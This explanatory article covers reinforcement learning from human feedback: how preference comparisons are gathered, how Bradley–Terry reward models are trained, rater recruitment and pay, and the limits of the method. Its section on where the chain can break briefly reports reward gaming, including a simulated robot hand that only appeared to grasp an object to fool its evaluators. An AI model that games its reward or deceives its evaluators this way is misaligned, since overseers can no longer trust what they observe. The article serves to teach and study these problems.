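# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how human judgments become a reward signal

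## What the method is and why the reward is learned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it mostly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare the language model's responses. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give each response a numerical score, which should be high when people would like the response. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the method by the same three processes: collecting feedback, modelling the reward, and optimizing the model that acts.

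### Why nobody writes the reward by hand

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in future. In a video game the points can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want a machine to do have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it is unclear how to write the right one, and a robot trained on a simple approximation will often earn a high reward without doing what the person wanted.

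It is also hard to write a formula that measures the quality of text. Researchers had long scored automatic summaries with ROUGE, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with one that a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) cite several critics who found that ROUGE tracks human judgments of quality poorly. In the paper's experiments, people preferred summaries produced by optimizing a learned reward to those produced by optimizing ROUGE.

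People can often pick the better of two attempts at a task, even when they could not perform the task themselves. For example, anyone can tell whether a many-jointed simulated robot has done a backflip or fallen, though hardly anyone could steer it through the flip.

People can write good responses as well as recognize them, so a language model can also be trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example responses. RLHF usually starts from a model already trained this way. But as Stiennon and colleagues explain, the fine-tuning objective raises the probability of human-written text without distinguishing an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. It also trains the model to reproduce careless examples along with good ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that good examples are expensive, and that for qualities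 such as tone or politeness, there is rarely a single correct response to write out.

A model learns the reward because asking a person to judge every response would be too expensive. In one training run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a language model wrote two million responses, but the researchers had at most 60,000 human judgments. The reward model predicts how raters (the people who judge responses) would judge the rest. Nearly every score that shapes the language model is therefore a prediction that no person has checked, and this causes many of RLHF's problems.

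### The language model as a policy

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which means a language model is already a policy. Training it makes responses that score well more likely and others less likely.

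Developers also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. They measure how far the policy has moved from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They estimate this by drawing many responses from the policy, calculating how many times more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference model, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues held the policy at 10 nats on passages of 24 tokens. At that distance, the policy typically gives its own passages about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model gives them, or a factor of about 1.5 per token.

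During training, a penalty proportional to the policy's divergence from the reference model is subtracted from the reward model's score. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy writing text similar to what the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores mean little on other text. When Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out, the policy produced strings like "easily easily easily". In their style experiments, raters judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

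A bug in that project accidentally showed that the reward determined the content of the text, while the reference model kept it fluent. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy towards whatever raters would like least. It also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed close to natural language. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

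### One prompt, one response, one number

RLHF on language models mostly treats the task as a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler pulls a lever and gets a payout, and the pull doesn't affect the next round. In the contextual version, the gambler sees some information before choosing a lever. In RLHF, the prompt is the context, the entire response is the action, and the score is the payout. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, in this way. In each episode, the model is given a random customer prompt and responds, and the episode ends when it receives a reward.

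This is a simplification of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each action changes the situation that follows. In a video game, for example, a move changes the screen, and a reward may come at any moment. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model scored a summary only once it was complete, although the training algorithm treated each token as a separate step. That single score doesn't show which sentence earned it, so the algorithm has to work this out statistically from many responses with different wordings and scores.

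The bandit view also treats every prompt as independent of the others. A prompt can include earlier turns of a conversation, but later events affect the score only if a rater foresaw them. Such events include what the user does with the answer and whether the conversation goes badly ten turns later.

The score is written r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response, because it has to depend on both. "Boil it for ten minutes" is a good response to someone who asks how to hard-boil an egg and a bad one to someone who asks how to warm a bottle of breast milk. A function of the response alone could reward only traits that are welcome nearly everywhere, such as correct spelling, and could not measure whether the response answered the question.

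### The pipeline

InstructGPT's customers asked for things like a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. In the preparatory stage, a person writes such a story, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on it and thousands of other examples. The resulting model can already follow instructions reasonably well, and it becomes both the starting point for the policy and the reference model.

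Now the model writes several bear stories of its own, and a rater compares them side by side and marks which are better. Raters do this for many thousands of prompts. The reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single number, the score. It trains on these comparisons until it tends to give higher scores to the responses that raters preferred.

In the last stage, people no longer rate responses. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's probabilities, while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again, although most of the comparisons used for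 InstructGPT were of responses from models whose only fine-tuning was supervised.

### From video games to chatbots

The idea of inferring what people want from their choices is older than machine learning; Casper and colleagues trace it to revealed preference theory in economics. Earlier researchers had trained small systems on human comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the approach up to deep neural networks. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose the better one. With 700 of these comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught one robot to do repeated backflips, a task that had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

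Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 queries each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat a comparable agent trained on the game's own points, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For style, 5,000 human judgments were enough. Raters preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time when the goal was cheerfulness and 86 percent when it was vivid description. Summarization went less well, even with 60,000 judgments. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters still preferred these extracts of Reddit posts to human-written summaries 96 percent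 of the time, which worried the researchers. They suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues took up summarization again the following year, with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters. They collected comparisons in large batches, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often raters agreed with the researchers. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times the size, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, 43 percent of the time. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference by only about 5 percent.

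In early 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to whatever customers typed. Raters preferred its responses to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released that November. In mid-2023, Casper and colleagues called RLHF a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still present the pipeline as the standard framework, alongside newer variants in which AI judges or automatic checks supply the reward.

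### Where the chain can break

RLHF uses a rater's judgment as a proxy for what somebody wants, and a score as a proxy for that judgment. The score then shapes the policy's behaviour. Casper and colleagues follow this chain in grouping the problems of RLHF into those with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Within each group they separate tractable problems, which better practice could address, from fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They acknowledge that this boundary is not sharp.

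Problems with the feedback arise before any model has learned from it. InstructGPT's raters had to guess what a customer meant from the prompt alone. Ouyang and colleagues say that the resulting model follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and they don't claim to have captured human values more broadly. Raters may also be unable to see what matters. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The copied summaries of 2019 were probably also a problem with the feedback. If raters did use copying as a shortcut, a more accurate reward model would only have reproduced the shortcut more closely.

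The reward model can be wrong even when the raters make no mistakes. Many scoring functions fit the same set of comparisons, and training may produce one that relies on an accidental feature of the preferred responses. A single function also has to represent raters who disagree. And it is trained to predict what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them. Optimizing a policy hard enough against such a score can raise the score while making the responses worse.

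The policy would still have problems even if every score were right. Users may send prompts that differ from those in training, and the policy can learn habits that work on the training prompts but fail on the new ones. Optimization also tends to make a model's writing less varied.

Casper and colleagues put a few problems outside these groups because those problems come from training the reward model and the policy together. Christiano and colleagues had encountered one in the video game Pong. A program with access to the game's points supplied the comparisons, so rater error played no part, but all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the game, and the policy had moved into situations that the early comparisons did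 not cover. Collecting new comparisons during training helps, but it can still miss some errors. If the reward model undervalues some kind of response, the policy gradually stops producing it, so raters stop seeing it and never make the comparisons that would have corrected the error.

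## How human judgments are collected

A comparison starts with a prompt, so whoever supplies the prompts decides what raters will judge. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, customers rarely phrased their requests to GPT-3 as instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues asked the raters to write suitable prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on uses that customers had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's models. Customers later tried early versions of InstructGPT on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them written by customers.

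The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, removed near-duplicates and screened the training prompts for personal details. Almost half of the prompts asked for new text, such as a story. Only 4 percent asked for a summary, the task earlier work had focused on. Over 96 percent of the data was in English.

### One rater's task

A language model picks its tokens partly by chance, so it can answer one prompt, such as the request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal, in many different ways. The rater received between four and nine responses, gave each an overall mark from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it ignored the instruction, contained violence or gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked the stories from best to worst, with ties for stories of similar quality. Raters could skip a prompt if they couldn't tell what the customer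 wanted.

A ranking of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is six for four responses and 36 for nine. Ranking saves reading, because judging those 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 responses instead of nine. But the 36 comparisons are not independent, because they all come from one person at one sitting, and misjudging one response can make up to eight of them wrong.

The researchers reduced each comparison to a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and dropped the ties. The reward model trained only on the order of each pair, so a narrow preference produced the same training data as a strong one. The researchers used the marks and the yes-or-no answers to evaluate finished models. To save money, they sent most comparisons to a single rater, so the data usually can't show whether a second person would have chosen differently.

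### Recruitment and instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75 percent agreement with their own judgments on the flagging and ranking, and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The law did not let them hire by demographic group, so they also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. They treated the cutoffs as flexible and made the final selection by judgment.

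A test like this favours people who already agree with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues also passed on their own preferences through written instructions and their answers to raters in a shared chat room. To check how much the choice of raters mattered, they hired a second group that had not taken the test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did, so the screening probably didn't produce the main result. Both groups came from the same suppliers, though, so the check provides little evidence about the wider public.

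OpenAI's instructions to raters asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the order of priority changed during the project. Raters were told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The guidelines OpenAI published come from the final evaluations. Under them, raters were to prefer a more helpful response over a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not on a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. In borderline cases, raters were to ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

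The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those the researchers used to judge the finished policy. The researchers did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not settled which ones, since that depends on where a customer uses the model. The model usually did what users asked even when this could cause harm. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

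The researchers also told raters to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, which may have affected InstructGPT's answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspect that raters favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

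### Forms of feedback

A rater can choose between two responses quickly, but the choice records only which one the rater liked better. Nathan Lambert (2026), in his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the preferred response need not be correct. If both responses give the wrong date for a battle, the rater can still prefer the clearer one, and the record won't show that both were wrong.

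Graded choices also record how strong the preference is. In Anthropic's early work on Claude, raters talked with the model and marked their preference between two replies on an eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that the reward model's training reduced these grades to a plain choice. Grades are also hard to compare between groups of raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from NVIDIA with six grades, from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction. Judgments from Scale AI's raters, who handled general, scientific and programming prompts, clustered around "better", while those from Translated's raters, who handled prompts in other languages, clustered near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier,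 leaving less difference between the responses.

Absolute ratings, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for each response, can show that every response to a prompt was bad, which a ranking can't. But one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and two responses with the same mark give no preference. Lambert says developers usually train on relative judgments and keep ratings as supporting information. Where only ratings exist, developers can turn the ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one.

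Chatbot users can rate a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They know what they meant by the prompt, while a hired rater has to guess. However, the ratings come only from users who choose to click, and each rating covers only one response. The standard reward model trains on pairs, so it can't use these ratings directly, but some methods can, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Some applications instead ask users to choose between two responses. Lambert cites a pair he received from ChatGPT as an example of how noisy this data can be, because the two responses were so similar in content.

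None of these forms records the reason for a judgment. The bear story may have won because of its ending, its length or its grammar, and which of these mattered has to be inferred from many other comparisons. Raters can explain their choice in a written critique, and Wang and colleagues required one or two sentences with every choice. A model that learns only from which response in a pair was preferred can't use these explanations, so critiques need a different training method. Raters can also edit a response, which produces a pair of versions that differ only where the rater made a change. Editing is precise, but it takes longer and, unlike comparing, requires the rater to be able to write the better version.

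### Who rates now, and at what cost

Early public datasets relied on crowd workers or volunteers, with limited quality control. By 2026, according to Lambert, professional workforces were producing the data for the most popular language models. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions contributed to the roughly 40,000 comparisons in the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, with three to five raters on each. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although these companies had the strongest models available to do the rating instead.

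Human judgments are expensive to buy. Lambert describes a six-week contract for about $500,000 as small. The supplier delivers data in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the data from the early batches while the two sides sort out the instructions. Buyers have to book raters for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Some suppliers delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that they never use in a final model.

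The price of a contract doesn't show how much of the money reaches the raters. Their pay can be very low. For an evaluation in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk earned one cent per comparison. They had to balance helpfulness against appropriate length, using weights that the researchers expressed as a vector. A worker who spent a minute on each comparison would have earned 60 cents an hour, and taking longer to read carefully would have lowered that rate. The researchers used these judgments to test a finished method rather than to train a reward model, so the rate doesn't show what developers pay for training data.

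There is less evidence on working conditions. OpenAI sent its InstructGPT raters an anonymous, voluntary survey and got 19 replies. Most respondents were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and six found the work repetitive. But more than half the team didn't reply, and these raters were in direct contact with the researchers, so their answers may not hold for thousands of people who work through a supplier. Lambert lists how raters' workplaces affect their judgments as one of the field's open questions.

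### What the responses on offer can teach

A comparison provides information only about the ways its two responses differ. Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a bear, and every rejected story is gibberish. A reward model can then get every comparison right by checking grammar, without learning what makes one grammatical story better than another. This does little harm while the policy still writes gibberish. Once the policy writes fluently, nearly all the scoring involves telling better fluent stories from worse ones, and the training data has no comparisons of that kind.

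For this reason, Lambert recommends collecting comparisons of responses from the model being trained or a closely related one. A public dataset can't provide these for every model. For example, the responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and a newer model will probably make different mistakes.

Responses can also be too similar to reveal how people's preferences differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that common training methods struggled to learn these differences because the candidate responses in existing datasets were so alike. If every bear story ends with a cheerful lesson about friendship, a reader who would prefer a sad ending can't show that by choosing among them. The researchers instead chose each set of candidates so that including one response made similar ones less likely to appear, and used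 this method to collect a new dataset from people around the world.

Gaps in the prompts have a similar effect. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the question. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn how to handle them.

### The quality of public preference data

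Few outsiders can inspect the data behind leading models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model came with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many researchers instead use public datasets, some of which contain labels supplied by an AI model. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five public datasets, ranging from about 10,000 prompts to more than 270,000 comparisons. They gave each pair of responses to a separate reward model and checked whether it scored the preferred response higher. In four of the datasets, it did so for only 70 to 80 percent of pairs.

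The reward model makes mistakes too, so its disagreement with 20 to 30 percent of the labels does not mean that all of those labels are wrong. Some of the disagreement also comes from how people built the pairs. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the responses and sometimes gave both responses in a pair the same score, which made the choice between them arbitrary. In HelpSteer2, human raters scored each response on five qualities, including complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues averaged the scores to determine the preferred response, which no rater had necessarily chosen.

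The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had more consistent labels because its makers put bugs into the rejected programs. But consistent labels don't guarantee that a model will improve at other tasks. Djuhera and colleagues trained two language models on each dataset with direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. With the code pairs, the Llama model's success rate on a programming test rose from 58 to 71 percent, but its score on a science test fell from 55 to 45 percent. The other model, Qwen, also improved at programming, without a similar fall in its science score.

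Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture of the five datasets, keeping pairs with clear prompts and a preferred response that the reward model also scored higher. The mixture was 30 percent smaller than the best single dataset, yet it raised the average benchmark result by about two points for Llama and two and a half for Qwen. They had also adjusted the balance of subjects, so the gain can't be attributed to better labels alone. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and programming, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the new responses.

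A further experiment on HelpSteer3 compared two filters. Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores raised the average result by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the widest score gaps lowered it by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. These differences are small, and the second filter also discarded about 60 percent of the data. Still, the result fits the idea that models learn distinctions from close comparisons that they can't learn from easy ones, even though raters are most likely to get close comparisons wrong.

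## How comparisons become a reward score

A preference dataset records only choices, so developers have to infer the scores. They assume a formula that gives the probability of each choice for any pair of scores, then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons.

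### From two scores to a probability

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, starts from the model's original form. Every item has a strength p, which is a positive number, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, judges should choose A three times out of four. A reward model can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so developers treat its score as the logarithm of the strength, p = e^r. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(x, A) gives:

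P(A preferred to B given x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. It gives 50 percent at zero and approaches 100 percent for large positive numbers and 0 percent for large negative ones. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A.

Suppose raters prefer one bear story, A, to another, B, 75 percent of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between their reward scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. If raters also prefer B to a third story, C, 75 percent of the time, the gap between A and C must be about 2.20. Adding gaps multiplies odds, so the odds for A over C are 9 to 1, and the model predicts that raters will choose A 90 percent of the time. It predicts this even if nobody has compared A with C, and a direct comparison could show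 that the prediction is wrong.

The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from a random utility model, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows. In this model, a rater perceives each response's true quality plus a random error, and prefers whichever response seems better at that moment. The rater therefore chooses response A over response B whenever the errors favour B by less than A's true advantage. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The probability that this difference is less than A's advantage is the sigmoid of that advantage, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Normally distributed errors would give a similar curve with a less convenient formula.

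Chess ratings turn wins and losses into scores in much the same way. But *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that chess has far more games than players, while RLHF has roughly as many responses as comparisons. A chess player's rating can be based on hundreds of games, but most responses appear in only a few comparisons, so the reward model has to estimate each score largely from what it has learned about other responses.

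### The training loss

The reward model starts with poor scores, and training adjusts its parameters to make the raters' choices more probable. The quantity that training reduces is called the loss. For one comparison it is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% | 0.127 |
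| +1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.313 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.127 |

The loss is small at a gap of +1, where the reward model ranks the two responses in the same order as the rater, and exactly 1 higher at a gap of −1, where the order is reversed. Training widens the gap with a strength proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected, which is 0.27 at a gap of +1 and 0.73 at −1. Pairs in the wrong order therefore change the model most, and pairs already in the right order with a wide gap hardly change it.

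The logarithm keeps the gap between two scores from growing too large when raters disagree. Suppose 100 raters compare two stories and 75 choose A. The average loss is lowest, at 0.562, when the gap is 1.10, which predicts a 75 percent preference for A. Equal scores give an average loss of 0.693. A gap of 3 gives about 0.80, because the loss is large for each of the 25 raters who chose B. Lambert notes that maximizing the average probability of the choices is a different objective from maximizing their average log-probability. In this example, maximizing the average probability would widen the gap without limit, because widening it always raises the total probability of the 75 choices for A by more than it lowers the total for the 25 choices for B.

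Most comparisons have only one rater, however, and the loss for a single choice always falls as the chosen text's score rises further above the other's. The reward model can learn that a preference is moderate only because it uses the same parameters to score many similar pairs, and raters' choices vary across those pairs. An estimate of 75 percent for two bear stories therefore comes mostly from other people's choices about other texts.

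Liu and colleagues show that this training is a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The language model inside the reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features, with 4,096 entries in Meta's LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The score is a weighted sum of these features, so the gap between two scores is the weighted sum of the differences between their features. If two responses have the same value for a feature, comparing them provides no information about that feature's weight. Ordinary logistic regression takes the features as fixed, but reward model training usually changes the language model too, so it adjusts the features along with their weights.

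### Inside the reward model

The reward model's new output layer gives a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token, as the original layer did. The model reads the prompt followed by the response, and the score is the number at the last token, usually an end-of-text marker. The last token is used because these models process text from left to right, so only its representation can include the whole response.

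A reward model that starts from a pretrained model doesn't have to learn language from the comparisons. Mostly for historical reasons, Ouyang and colleagues started from a version of GPT-3 that had been trained on public language tasks. They got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised fine-tuned model.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, for policies of every size. The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as the model that scored its outputs. A reward model as large as that policy could predict held-out comparisons better, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computing power.

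According to Lambert, developers usually train a reward model on the data only once, because further passes lead to overfitting, where the model memorizes particular comparisons and gets worse at predicting new ones. Ouyang and colleagues initially saw overfitting within a single pass. A ranking of nine responses puts each response into eight comparisons, so when they shuffled all the comparisons together, the model trained on the same response up to eight times. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one ranking together and averaging their losses. A ranking of nine responses then counted no more than a ranking of four, and the model had to process each response only once.

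One pass over the data is a rule of thumb, but the best number of passes can depend on the test. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons by crowd workers. The models predicted held-out MultiPref comparisons better after two passes than after three. But the third pass improved results on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, mainly in the part that checks whether a response keeps to the prompt. The researchers suspect the extra pass helped the model learn to recognize off-topic responses but also made it overfit to other patterns in MultiPref.

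### What the number means

A score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Suppose a reward model gives two answers about boiling eggs scores of 2 and 1, and two bear stories scores of 5 and 3. If somebody adds 100 to both egg scores, the gap between them is still 1 and the predicted preference is still 73 percent. More generally, adding any function f(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, because it cancels in the subtraction:

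(r(x, A) + f(x)) − (r(x, B) + f(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Comparisons of responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine whether the better egg answer deserves a higher score than the better bear story. The reward model still scores both, but how the two scores compare depends on the model's starting parameters and side effects of training, because no rater has compared the two responses.

The overall level of the scores can drift a long way. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found that their best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard set of test responses. They advise comparing such scores only between responses to the same prompt. A developer can use them to keep the best of ten responses to each prompt, but can't sensibly filter a dataset by discarding every response that scores below zero.

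Comparing average scores is safer when two language models answer the same prompts, because the offsets add equally to both averages and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Ouyang and colleagues chose among supervised fine-tuned models this way, and found that the average score predicted human preferences better than the usual measure, the model's loss on held-out examples.

Developers often recentre the scores before reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by one constant so that responses written by raters averaged zero. This gives zero a rough meaning, but removing offsets that vary between prompts requires a reference point for each prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that once the reward of one reference response is fixed, a unique reward function fits the data best. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selecting responses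 across prompts, includes a correction that subtracts one offset per prompt, leaving the order of responses to the same prompt unchanged. A score of zero still represents higher quality on a prompt with an excellent reference response than on one with a careless reference response.

Raters could compare responses to different prompts, which would put the scores for those prompts on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this. It also shows that, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, which makes raters' choices more reliable. But it isn't obvious what it means to prefer an answer about eggs to a story about a bear, and a rater might end up judging which request was more interesting.

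The size of the gap between two scores corresponds to a probability. Doubling every score would turn a 75 percent preference into a 90 percent one, which the data could contradict. But that probability measures how consistently people choose one response, which can differ from how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 99 percent of raters prefer a story without a spelling mistake to the same story with one. The gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. If only 60 percent prefer an accurate medical answer to a subtly wrong one, because the error is hard to spot, the gap is about 0.4. Training to raise the average score would then reward correcting the spelling about eleven times as much as correcting the medical answer.

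### Where the assumptions fail

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model: one number captures everything that matters about a response, preferences are transitive, the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, and comparisons are independent of each other and of who makes them. It adds that real data often violates these assumptions.

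When a single score combines all of a response's qualities, enough of some strength can offset any weakness. A slightly rude but very informative response can get the same score as a polite but vague one, and the score doesn't show which it was. If a rater would never accept a dangerous instruction, however well written, a score that adds up merits can only approximate that rule with a very large penalty.

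Transitivity means that if raters prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people can violate this when they judge different comparisons by different qualities. For example, a rater might prefer story A to B for its plot, B to C for its humour, and C to A because A is far too long. If raters make each of these choices 75 percent of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50 percent for every pair and the scores don't reflect the raters' clear preferences. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this problem because it does without a single score and treats training as a game between two players.

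Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without being circular. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 75 percent. These preferences satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires the preference for A over C to be at least as strong as each of the other two. But given the first two preferences, the Bradley–Terry model requires 90 percent for A over C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the model's best fit predicts about 68 percent for A over B and for B over C, and 82 percent for A over C, instead of 75 percent for each.

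*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity on choices made by language models. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations of transitivity were statistically significant for every combination of model and dataset, even with controls for wording and order. This matters where language models supply the comparisons, but it isn't evidence about how often human raters violate transitivity.

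The third assumption is that raters' judgments are equally noisy for every comparison. Two short jokes might differ in quality as much as two long proofs do, but raters will make more mistakes comparing the proofs. The model can represent a less predictable choice only as a smaller gap between the two scores, so it can't distinguish responses that are nearly equal in quality from responses that are hard to judge. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a reward model could also learn how much the evaluations of a response vary.

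A response's position on the screen may also influence raters. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether raters favoured the response they read last or whether stronger language models had written more of the second responses. The standard formula has no term for position. If the order is random, a bias toward the second response only adds noise, but if one language model's responses usually come second, they will get higher scores than they deserve.

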